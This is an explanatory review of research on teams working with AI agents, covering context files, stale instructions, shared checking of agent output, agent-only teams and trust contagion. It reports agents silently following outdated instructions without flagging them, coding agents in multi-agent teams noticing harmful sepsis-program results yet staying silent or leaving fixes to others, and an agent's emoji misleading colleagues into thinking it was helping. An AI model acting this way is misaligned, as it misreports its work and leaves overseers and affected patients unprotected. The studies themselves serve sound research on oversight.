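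### Instructions in a file

Software teams have gone furthest in establishing a shared understanding with agents. They keep a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, alongside their code, and the agent receives it at the start of each session. The file typically describes the project, its test commands and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file.

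Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written a context file. When the agents used files they had generated, the success rate was 0.5 percentage points lower on the first set and 2 points lower on the second, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The generated files also raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Agents did better with files written by developers than with generated ones, but the gain of 2.4 points over having no file could also be due to chance, and the developers' files raised the cost by up to 19%.

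The agents did follow the instructions. They used a certain software tool 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But the project descriptions didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In 288 runs, Claude succeeded 53% of the time without a file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 59% of the time without a file and 57% with one. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had mostly made design or programming mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. The study used at most 17 tasks, so it could have missed a difference of about 10 points. One specific warning did seem useful. In a project whose file mentioned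 that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, Claude ran it less often.

These experiments don't show that written context is useless to a team. Each agent worked alone on a task with a clear description, and the researchers had rewritten the descriptions of the 138 tasks to make them precise. The descriptions already included much of what a colleague would have had to explain. The scoring also depended on whether the code passed tests, and code can pass every test while doing something the team no longer wants.

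### When the file is out of date

Because agents follow instructions so readily, an outdated one can do harm. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on projects whose instruction file contained one outdated line. The agents used an old command for running tests in 78 of 80 runs and followed an old procedure in 55 of 80. They ignored an old location for some code in all 84 runs, because they found the right file almost immediately. In the 133 runs where they used the outdated information, they mentioned the instruction file beforehand only twice, so a person watching would rarely have learned where the mistake came from.

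Correcting the line solved the problem completely. Deleting it worked almost as well for the test command but less well for the procedure, where agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

Keeping a file correct is harder than correcting one known error. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists common faults, including files that nobody has updated since an agent generated them and files with contradictory rules. Information can also go out of date while an agent is working. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent relies on what it read earlier and wrongly answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

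Software can detect some outdated documents. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents led agents, at least twice, to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project's developer added a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if the code has changed but the matching document hasn't. Such a program can't detect a decision that people made in a meeting and haven't yet put into the code.

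### Three teams at Microsoft

Lindley and colleagues studied this problem in three teams. They interviewed and observed four members of a small scientific team that analysed biological data with agents. The team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared repository. Before an analysis, an agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team discussed the answers. Three people each gave a different answer to one question, and until then they hadn't noticed that they disagreed. The sessions gave the team a common language, but much of the discussion never reached the repository or the agent. When someone handed over an analysis, the next person often received the code without the reasons behind it.

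The researchers also studied seven members of a machine-learning research team, who stayed aligned through weekly meetings and two-week work cycles. Between meetings, people believed they were pursuing the same goal but had slightly different ideas of what counted as success. Agents made this worse by increasing the amount of code and analysis the team produced, so each person understood a smaller share of it.

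The remaining team was the researchers' own, which kept its goals, plans and transcripts of all its meetings in a repository called the Assembly from March to October 2026. The team's agents consulted the written goals and plans first, but the researchers kept developing their ideas in conversation, often without updating those documents. The new ideas might be in one of the 186 transcripts, but it was hard to tell what an agent had taken into account. Google's Team Agent caused similar trouble when it cited outdated notes as if they were settled.

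In all three teams, people and agents had access to plenty of shared information, but Lindley and colleagues say they also needed coordination continuity, the extent to which people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. A goal or plan can stay the same while its status changes, for example from current to historical or from accepted to opposed. Status can also differ between colleagues, as when one considers a result verified and another doesn't. An agent that retrieves the right document may therefore still be unable to determine whether to act on it.

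### A plan that outlives the decision

The paper describes a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. The app team could go through it in a week.

- Build: On Monday, Maya, Tom and Ana agree to give refunds as store credit. Tom writes this into the plan in the repository.
- Act: The agent reads the plan and writes a help page about store credit.
- Drift: On Wednesday, Maya and Tom decide to return the money to customers' cards instead, because customers dislike store credit. Ana is away. The transcript of the meeting goes into the repository, but nobody changes the plan.
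- Rebuild: On Thursday, Ana asks the agent to email 20,000 customers about refunds. Before sending anything, the agent points out that the plan and Wednesday's transcript conflict, and asks Maya which one applies. She confirms the change, and Tom corrects the plan and adds the reason.

Without the last step, the agent would have sent 20,000 people a promise that the company no longer intended to keep. Better search wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent could already find both documents. The plan's date wouldn't have helped either, since most of what the team wrote on Monday still holds. The agent had to know both what to ask and who could decide. Ana had missed the meeting, so she would have confirmed the old plan if the agent had asked her.

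Lindley and colleagues call the point just before the email goes out a consequential moment, because the agent is about to rely on something that may no longer hold, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. They recommend that systems prompt people to rebuild their understanding at such moments, in proportion to the stakes, and ask for clarification when the answer would change what happens next. Between those moments, systems should show people changes in the status of plans that affect their work. Teams should also record the reasons for important decisions, make clear who verifies what, and keep up their conventions for updating documents. These practices are meant to help people and agents interpret documents, not merely find them. People don't all have to agree, and the researchers want systems to leave useful disagreements visible instead of quietly choosing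 one side.

Nobody has yet tested whether applying the framework to new teams improves their coordination. The three cases can't confirm the framework because they helped produce it. They were also small, one was the researchers' own team, and AI helped analyse the other two. Teams misunderstood their own goals long before they had agents. The new problem seems to be that an agent can turn an outdated plan into finished work before the next meeting.

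Recognising a consequential moment may be the hardest part to put into practice. An agent won't ask about an outdated plan if it doesn't detect that the plan is outdated, but checking every old line before acting would mean asking Maya too many questions.

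## Why might nobody check the agent's work when everybody could?

When several people could check an agent's work, each may leave it to the others, or check less carefully because the others are looking too. This can happen even when everyone knows agents make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with older automated systems. In these experiments, people often checked less when they shared the job, though in some, two people still caught far more mistakes than one.

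Suppose an agent posts a price list for the shopping app in a channel that Maya, Tom and Ana all read, and one of the prices is wrong. The mistake could get past them in several ways:

- Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Tom assumes that Maya or Ana will check the list and goes back to his code, while they make the same assumption about him.
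- Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone. All three open the list, but each of them only skims it.
- Automation bias means relying on an automated system instead of looking at the other available information. Ana notices the odd price but assumes that the agent took it from the right file.

Automation bias doesn't require colleagues. If Ana worked alone with the agent, she would have nobody to leave the check to, but she could still trust the list too much.

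The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané named diffusion of responsibility in 1968. In their experiment, students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like one of the others having a seizure. The more people a student believed were listening, the less likely the student was to get help. Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when everyone is doing the same thing. Reading an agent's draft in a shared channel often meets all of these conditions. For example, nobody can tell from the channel whether a colleague studied the draft or only opened it.

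*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment on automation bias in people working alone. Eighty students flew a simulated plane. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and half had to watch the instruments themselves. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed about four of six wrong instructions from it, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. The aid still improved overall performance, from 84 correct responses to 89.

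Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more of both kinds of error. People can therefore hand responsibility to a machine as well as to colleagues, and in a team with an agent they may do both at once.

### When three reviewers are worse than one

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of the errors in an agent's drafts and misses 40%. If three reviewers each catch 60%, an error gets through only when all three miss it:

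0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The team misses 6.4% of the errors. But if each reviewer relaxes because of the other two and catches only 25%, the result is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

The three now miss 42%, slightly more than one careful reviewer, and the company pays for three readings instead of one.

If a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors, three reviewers do worse than one only if each catches less than about 26%. If each slips to 45%, together they miss only 17%, compared with 40% for the lone reviewer. Moderate loafing therefore removes much of the benefit of extra reviewers, but not all of it.

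The calculation assumes that all reviewers are equally good, that someone fixes every error anyone catches, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so that one person missing an error makes the others no more likely to miss it. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose 60% of an agent's errors are obvious to everyone, while the other 40% are plausible inventions that nobody would question. Each reviewer still catches 60%, but three reviewers together miss 40%, the same as one would alone.

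Engineers use the same arithmetic to justify backup parts. If one part fails one time in ten, three independent parts all fail only one time in a thousand. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people know about their backups and may put in less effort. They cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Two or three people then do better than one, but a larger crew eventually does worse.

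### The chance that nobody checks

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, covers the case in which some people don't check at all. Each of *n* people decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who checks loses *c*. If nobody checks, each person loses *b*, which is more than *c*. One check is enough to save everyone from losing *b*.

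A person working alone would always check, because *c* is less than *b*. In a group, each person would prefer somebody else to do it. The game has a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone skips the check with the same probability *q* and nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. For this to hold, checking and skipping must cost the same on average. Checking costs *c*. Skipping costs *b*, but only if the other *n* − 1 people skip as well, so

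c = b × q^(n−1)

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all *n* people skip is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(nobody checks) = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results when a check costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent (*c*/*b* = 0.2).

| People who could check | Chance that each person skips | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
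| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding people makes it more likely that nobody checks, although the chance never rises above 20%, the value of *c*/*b*.

In this model, a more reliable agent can leave more errors undetected. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always finds any error, while an undetected error wastes 500 minutes of each person's time. If one draft in ten contains an error, an unchecked draft wastes an average of 50 minutes per person, and *c*/*b* is 0.2. If a better agent makes an error in only one draft in 20, the average loss falls to 25 minutes and *c*/*b* rises to 0.4. The chance that none of five people checks then rises from 13% to 32%. The share of all drafts with an undetected error rises from 1.3% to 1.6%, even though the agent makes half as many errors. That share starts to fall only when errors are so rare that even a person working alone wouldn't check.

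In the game, checking is equally burdensome for every player, they all lose the same amount if nobody checks, and they can't talk to each other. On a real team, Tom can write in the chat that he is checking the prices, and Maya may have more to lose than he does because she approves the release. The game also has other equilibria, in which one particular person always checks and the others never do, so the work is always checked. A team can reach one of these by agreeing whose job it is. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model explains how sensible people who all want the work checked can end up with nobody checking it.

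### What people do when they share the monitoring

Skitka tested whether a second person protects a crew against automation bias. She compared 48 students flying a simulated plane alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls and the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while doing arithmetic problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.3 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka and colleagues, reports the same result.

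Warning the students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6, but had no effect on missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions affected neither. The experiment can't show why the second person was no help, because Skitka didn't record who looked at which instruments. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the arithmetic may have kept them too busy to check.

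Experienced professionals can show automation bias too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with similar traps. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

 

Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

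In a 2016 experiment, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much people checked an automated system's work. The 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, they watched the system make 144 decisions and could verify each one by clicking on two readings. Some worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

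People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, and people with a partner checked 85. The gap grew over time, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less. Between them, the two partners in a pair checked an average of 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. The pairs may have had a small advantage that the experiment had too few participants to confirm. If both partners had checked as many decisions as people did alone, and chosen independently which to check, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed during the experiment, so nobody missed an actual error.

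*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs again did no better than individuals. But when people sharing the monitoring expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. This suggests that people had checked less partly because nobody would know they had.

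### When a second pair of eyes does help

Cymek's 2024 study is the best evidence that shared checking doesn't always fail. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people, each as good as those working alone, would have found about 65%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, but these were rare, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for individuals.

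In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but actually followed a script, which was perfect for three-quarters of the experiment and then missed every target. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, which was less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent but not significantly less than people working alone spent. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%.

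Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews help explain the difference. In a simulated chemical plant where people had several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they could see the results of a highly reliable first inspector. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals. In another experiment, people checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been very reliable, but not if the reviewer had been less reliable.

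An office worker reading an agent's draft is probably more like the participants in the chemical plant experiment than those who searched images, because she has other work to do and may know that a good colleague has already approved the draft. The participants who searched images had no other task. However, all these experiments used strangers and scripted or conventional automation, whereas colleagues can talk to each other and a language model can give reasons for its answer even when the answer is wrong.

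### When the partner is a machine

People may also loaf when their only partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected and marked for defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

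Both groups spent about the same time on the boards and uncovered about the same area with the mouse. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that those with the robot looked without seeing, although they didn't measure attention directly. If so, a team can't tell whether someone checked a document properly from signs of effort, such as how long that person had it open.

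The researchers describe this as possible social loafing, but automation bias would explain it equally well. Each student worked with one machine and no human partner, and had seen the machine get everything right for over an hour. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how many people receive the same marked boards.

### Code review and calls for help

Software teams use code review to ensure that somebody checks each change. At least one colleague typically reads it before it joins the shared code. For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Thode and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, about the future of code review. The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on reviews. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on them, 30% about the same and 23% less. Many expected AI to produce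 far more code for people to read.

Many also expected an AI to look at the code before a person does. The person would then be a second inspector, who may check less carefully if the first seems reliable. One developer worried that an AI would fail to catch a mistake "because it generated it", which is again the problem of independence. Another expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. Developers still wanted human review, partly for legal reasons. The survey recorded expectations and didn't measure who reads agent-written code or how carefully.

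A user of Google's Team Agent described a related problem that had already occurred. When someone asked for help in the team's chat and the agent reacted to the message, colleagues said nothing because they assumed somebody was handling it, but the agent wasn't helping. The user called this a "bystander effect". Qadri and colleagues heard this account from only one interviewee, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

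Another user explained that colleagues use emoji to show they have noticed a message or taken care of it, so the agent's emoji left people trying to work out what it meant. The emoji looked like evidence that someone was helping, which gave each of Team Agent's users a better reason to stay silent than Darley and Latané's students had, since the students didn't know whether anyone else was helping.

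### When the whole team consists of agents

Agents can also leave problems for each other to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each coding agent. The coding agents couldn't message each other. The teams included no people.

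One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even at $500 for each of the other 73, the average came to $1,445.

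The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's general ability was therefore a poor predictor of how safely a team of its copies would work.

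To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the ordinary teams, an agent noticed harm in an average of 27% of the sepsis runs and 7% of the news runs. Some agents that noticed harm left the repair to another agent, some argued that none was needed, and others said nothing and handed in their part.

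The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. In one, the manager made a coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis gain was left after the researchers accounted statistically for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

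| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: gain left | News: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis job, which fits diffusion of responsibility. They accounted for only 16% on the news job, and even that could be due to chance, so something else must explain most of the gap there. The safety lead's effect also varied by model and job. On the sepsis job, the lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and by 16 to 38 points with three other models, but made almost no difference with Opus 4.1. On the news job, a lead without the document had little effect.

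Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The gap also did not reliably close when all eight coding agents were told that each was personally responsible for the whole program's safety and should fix any problem it saw. On the sepsis job, making one agent responsible worked better than making everyone responsible, as the volunteer's dilemma would suggest.

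The comparison with people has limits. An agent that keeps to its assigned part may just be following instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents that freely exceed their assignments can also be dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the agents' behaviour, so they can't be sure that testing and fixing caused the higher scores. Higher safety scores also came with higher costs, so the single agents were more cautious rather than better at both goals. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work.

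## How does one person's trust in an agent spread to the rest of the team?

One person's trust in an agent spreads mainly through what they say about it and what colleagues see them do with its work. How far it spreads depends on how much those colleagues trust the person. Researchers call this trust contagion, and the term also covers distrust. For example, someone with little experience of an agent may decide whether to check its draft based on what a colleague said about it.

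Little of the research covers groups. In *AI-teaming*, a 2024 review of the field, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues note that most studies measure one person's trust in one AI. The National Academies committee thought that trust in an AI depends partly on reputation and gossip, but the model of trust in its report includes only two parties.

### Trust in the agent, in colleagues and in the team

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something. Ana, who writes to customers of the shopping app, may trust the agent to draft her emails, trust Tom to tell her when the payment code changes, and trust the team as a whole to release a working app. She could think the agent is unreliable and still trust the team, because she knows Tom checks everything the agent writes. She could also trust the agent but lose trust in Tom after he forwards one of its drafts without reading it.

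In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) tested whether an AI member lowers these kinds of trust. Students planned a fitness app by text chat, and each had information that the others needed. In almost half of the teams, the researchers said that the software developer was an AI, but another student played the part. The first experiment had 247 pairs and the second had 106 teams of three.

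In the pairs, people trusted an AI partner's competence and reliability less than a human partner's (3.95 against 4.25 on a five-point scale). Emotional trust, such as feeling free to talk about difficulties, did not differ reliably. Trust in the team as a whole averaged 3.80 with an AI and 4.00 without one, but this difference could be due to chance. In the teams of three, neither trust in the developer nor trust in the team differed reliably. People who trusted their teammates more also trusted the team more, whether or not it included an AI.

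The two experiments do not establish that people accept an AI more easily when another human is present, because Georganta and Ulfert did not compare them directly and 106 teams are too few to rule out a modest difference. The supposed AI also had a student's abilities, so people had little reason to distrust it. In the pairs, students who played an AI trusted their partners less than students who played a human developer did. They may therefore have written to their partners differently, so the AI label may not be the only reason their partners trusted them less.

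An agent can lose people's trust without damaging their trust in each other. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023), a person played an AI teammate that behaved unethically. Participants' trust in the AI fell but had recovered by the third mission, and their trust in the human teammate was mostly unaffected.

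### Too much trust and too little

Trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at a given task. Suppose the agent's summaries of test results are right 99 times in 100, but its estimates of when a feature will be ready are right only 60 times in 100. Tom trusts the agent too little if he reruns every test before believing a summary. Ana trusts it too much if she announces a launch date based on its estimate. Both might make these errors because they rate the agent "fairly trustworthy" overall instead of judging each task separately.

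Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in an AI tends to fall over time because people expect too much at first, whereas trust among humans tends to grow. A fall is an improvement if it brings trust closer to the agent's real reliability. When trust spreads between teammates, it can likewise become more or less accurate. If Tom tells Ana that the agent is excellent, he may be thinking of test summaries, while she takes it as a reason to believe the launch date.

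### What colleagues say and do

*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin et al., 2025) examined trust in an AI through both people's judgments and their behavior. In an online experiment, people with work experience learned what a human teammate thought of an AI and then judged how trustworthy it was. A separate observational study measured how far people relied on an AI with a physical form, with incentives to make the choice matter. In both studies, a teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The link disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

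The experiment is better evidence of influence than an observational study, where two people may trust an AI equally because they both saw it do well. But the studies fit the idea that people learn from colleagues' actions as well as their opinions. Ana might notice that Tom pastes the agent's test summaries straight into his reports, while Maya rewrites every email the agent drafts. Ana then has an idea of what each thinks of the agent, even though neither has mentioned it. She could be wrong, since Tom may have checked the summaries in private and Maya may rewrite everyone's emails.

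*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that trust or distrust in an AI member could spread faster when the teammate spreading it was trustworthy. The researchers interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI about how they reacted when a teammate spread trust or distrust in an AI member. The interviews show how people explain a change of mind, but not how often it happens or how large it is.

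In that study, the teammate spreading the opinion could be an AI. This may become more common in offices as agents review each other's work, because an agent that approves another agent's draft is in effect vouching for that agent.

A vice president who tried the agent once may influence more people than a junior analyst who uses it every day, though the analyst is probably the better judge of it. A shared chat can help because colleagues can see for themselves how the agent succeeds or fails at other people's requests. They still see only a sample of its work, and people may share the most striking examples, such as the screenshot of Team Agent's polite reply to an engineering lead.

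### Does distrust spread more easily?

Distrust may well spread more easily than trust, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one laboratory experiment with 40 people. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*, linked pairs of teams that flew simulated reconnaissance missions from different parts of the United States. Each team had two humans and an AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and from one team to the other.

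Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI largely by working with it. Word of mouth, especially when negative, mattered more between teams. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust. People may therefore discount a complaint from another department, but if they have never used that department's agent, they have no experience of their own to compare with the complaint.

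The experiment had only forty participants, which makes ten pairs of teams if every human team member was a participant. People could also judge the drone crew's AI by a fairly clear standard, whereas colleagues may disagree about whether an agent's marketing copy is good. None of the studies of contagion described here followed a language-model agent through weeks of work in an established team.

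Another weakness is that most measures of trust in such teams are subjective and miss changes from moment to moment, as Zhou, Yin and colleagues point out in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*. Someone may report less trust after hearing a complaint but use the agent as before. Duan lists a manuscript under review, *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*, whose title suggests that a change in trust needn't change how well a team works.

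*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) looked for a different sign of contagion, the extent to which people's choice of words came to match their teammates'. In the study, 42 people played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a planted teammate, who expressed high, neutral or low trust in the AI. Using a planted teammate let the researchers decide what opinion people heard, so that opinion couldn't simply reflect how well the AI performed.

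### A model of trust passed from person to person

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, modeled mathematically how trust spreads from person to person in teams of several people and several robots. Their "trust inference and propagation" (TIP) model represents trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It separates direct experience, which people get by working with a robot, from indirect experience, which they get from a colleague.

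The model describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers fix its shape. Alpha (α) stands for the person's good experiences with the robot and beta (β) for the bad ones. The expected trust is

μ = α / (α + β)

Suppose Ana's trust in the agent follows Beta(8, 2). Her expected trust is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8.

Direct experience adds to both numbers. After working session *k*,

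αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + s × pₖ

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f × p̄ₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the session's decisions that the agent got right, and p̄ₖ is the share it got wrong. The gains *s* and *f* set how strongly successes and failures affect this person's trust. If both gains are 10 and the agent gets six of ten decisions right, Ana's trust moves from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(14, 6), and its expected value falls to 0.7.

Word of mouth works differently, because what counts is how far the colleague's opinion lies from her own. Call Ana *x*, her colleague Maya *y* and the agent *A*. When Maya tells Ana how much she trusts the agent, the update is

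αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ŝ × tₖ(x,y) × [tₖ(y,A) − tₖ₋₁(x,A)]⁺

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f̂ × tₖ(x,y) × [tₖ₋₁(x,A) − tₖ(y,A)]⁺

- αₖ₋₁ and βₖ₋₁ are Ana's good and bad experiences before the conversation, and αₖ and βₖ are the values after it.
- tₖ(x,y) is Ana's trust in Maya.
- tₖ(y,A) is the trust in the agent that Maya reports.
- tₖ₋₁(x,A) is Ana's own trust in the agent before the conversation.
- ŝ and f̂ are Ana's gains for good and bad news from other people.
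- The raised plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, so only one of the two lines changes anything.

Ana respects Maya and trusts her at 0.9. Maya says that her own trust in the agent is only 0.3. The gap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and since Maya's opinion is the lower one, only β changes. Guo and colleagues don't publish the gains they estimated, so take f̂ to be 10 for the sake of the example:

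β = 2 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 6.5

Ana's belief is now Beta(8, 6.5), so her expected trust is 8 / 14.5, or about 0.55. One conversation lowered it by about 0.25, even though the agent had done nothing.

If Ana had trusted Maya at only 0.2, β would have risen by 1 instead of 4.5, and Ana's trust in the agent would have fallen only to 0.73. If she had not trusted Maya at all, Maya's opinion would have had no effect. This matches Erengin and colleagues' studies, in which the link disappeared when people thought less of their teammate. Other people's opinions also have less effect on someone with more experience of the agent. Had Ana started with Beta(80, 20), which is the same trust of 0.8 based on ten times as much experience, Maya's opinion would have lowered it only to 0.77.

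The formula also suggests a simple reason why distrust might spread further. Ana's trust starts at 0.8, so a colleague's trust can be at most 0.2 above hers but as much as 0.8 below it. With equal gains for good and bad news, the most enthusiastic colleague possible would raise her trust to 0.83, and the most hostile would lower it to 0.47. Bad news would then change people's trust more than good news if they began with high expectations of an AI, even if they gave both kinds equal weight. To show that people take complaints more seriously than praise, an experiment would have to start them near the middle of the scale.

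### How well the model fits

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who looked for threats in images with the help of two simulated drones. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and had three seconds to decide about each of ten locations. They then rated that drone and sent the rating to their teammate. After seeing the teammate's rating, they rated the teammate and the drone they had not worked with.

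The table compares the model's typical error (root mean square error) on the 0-to-1 scale with that of a version that ignored word of mouth.

| Drone | TIP | Direct experience only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| 60% accurate | 0.082 | 0.107 |

Including word of mouth reduced the model's error by about a third for the better drone and a quarter for the worse one. The model followed most people's ratings closely, but it did less well for those whose trust swung up and down.

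However, the comparison is biased towards TIP. For each person and drone, the full model has six adjustable parameters and the simpler one has four, and the researchers measured the error on the same 16 ratings they used to fit the models. A model with more parameters will nearly always do better on such a test. Fitting both models to the first ten sessions and comparing how well they predict the last five would be more convincing.

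The procedure also made it likely that one person's trust would affect another's. People saw their teammate's rating of a drone they had not just worked with, and then immediately had to rate it themselves. They shared a bonus for team performance, so they had good reason to be honest, and the model assumes that they were. Opinions in an office are vaguer, and a colleague who fears for her job or chose the agent herself may not say what she really thinks. A single rating also can't show that an agent is good at test summaries and bad at launch dates.

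### When one agent's mistake counts against the others

A person's trust in one agent can also spread to other agents. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each machine by its own record, from system-wide trust, in which they judge several machines as a unit. When trust is system-wide, one unreliable machine lowers trust in the reliable ones, which is known as the pull-down effect.

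TIP's equations assume component-specific trust, meaning that the bad drone's errors don't affect trust in the good one. The model fitted the ratings reasonably well under this assumption. But the drones were easy to tell apart, because they had different names and colours and people rated them separately after every session. In a chat where several agents post under similar names, people may not know which one made a mistake.

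Joseph Lyons and his colleagues studied the pull-down effect with fighter pilots and drone swarms. He told PsyPost, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that the sample was small and that the findings need to be replicated with other people and in other kinds of work. The researchers also want to know whether training the operators or using different kinds of drone would weaken the effect.

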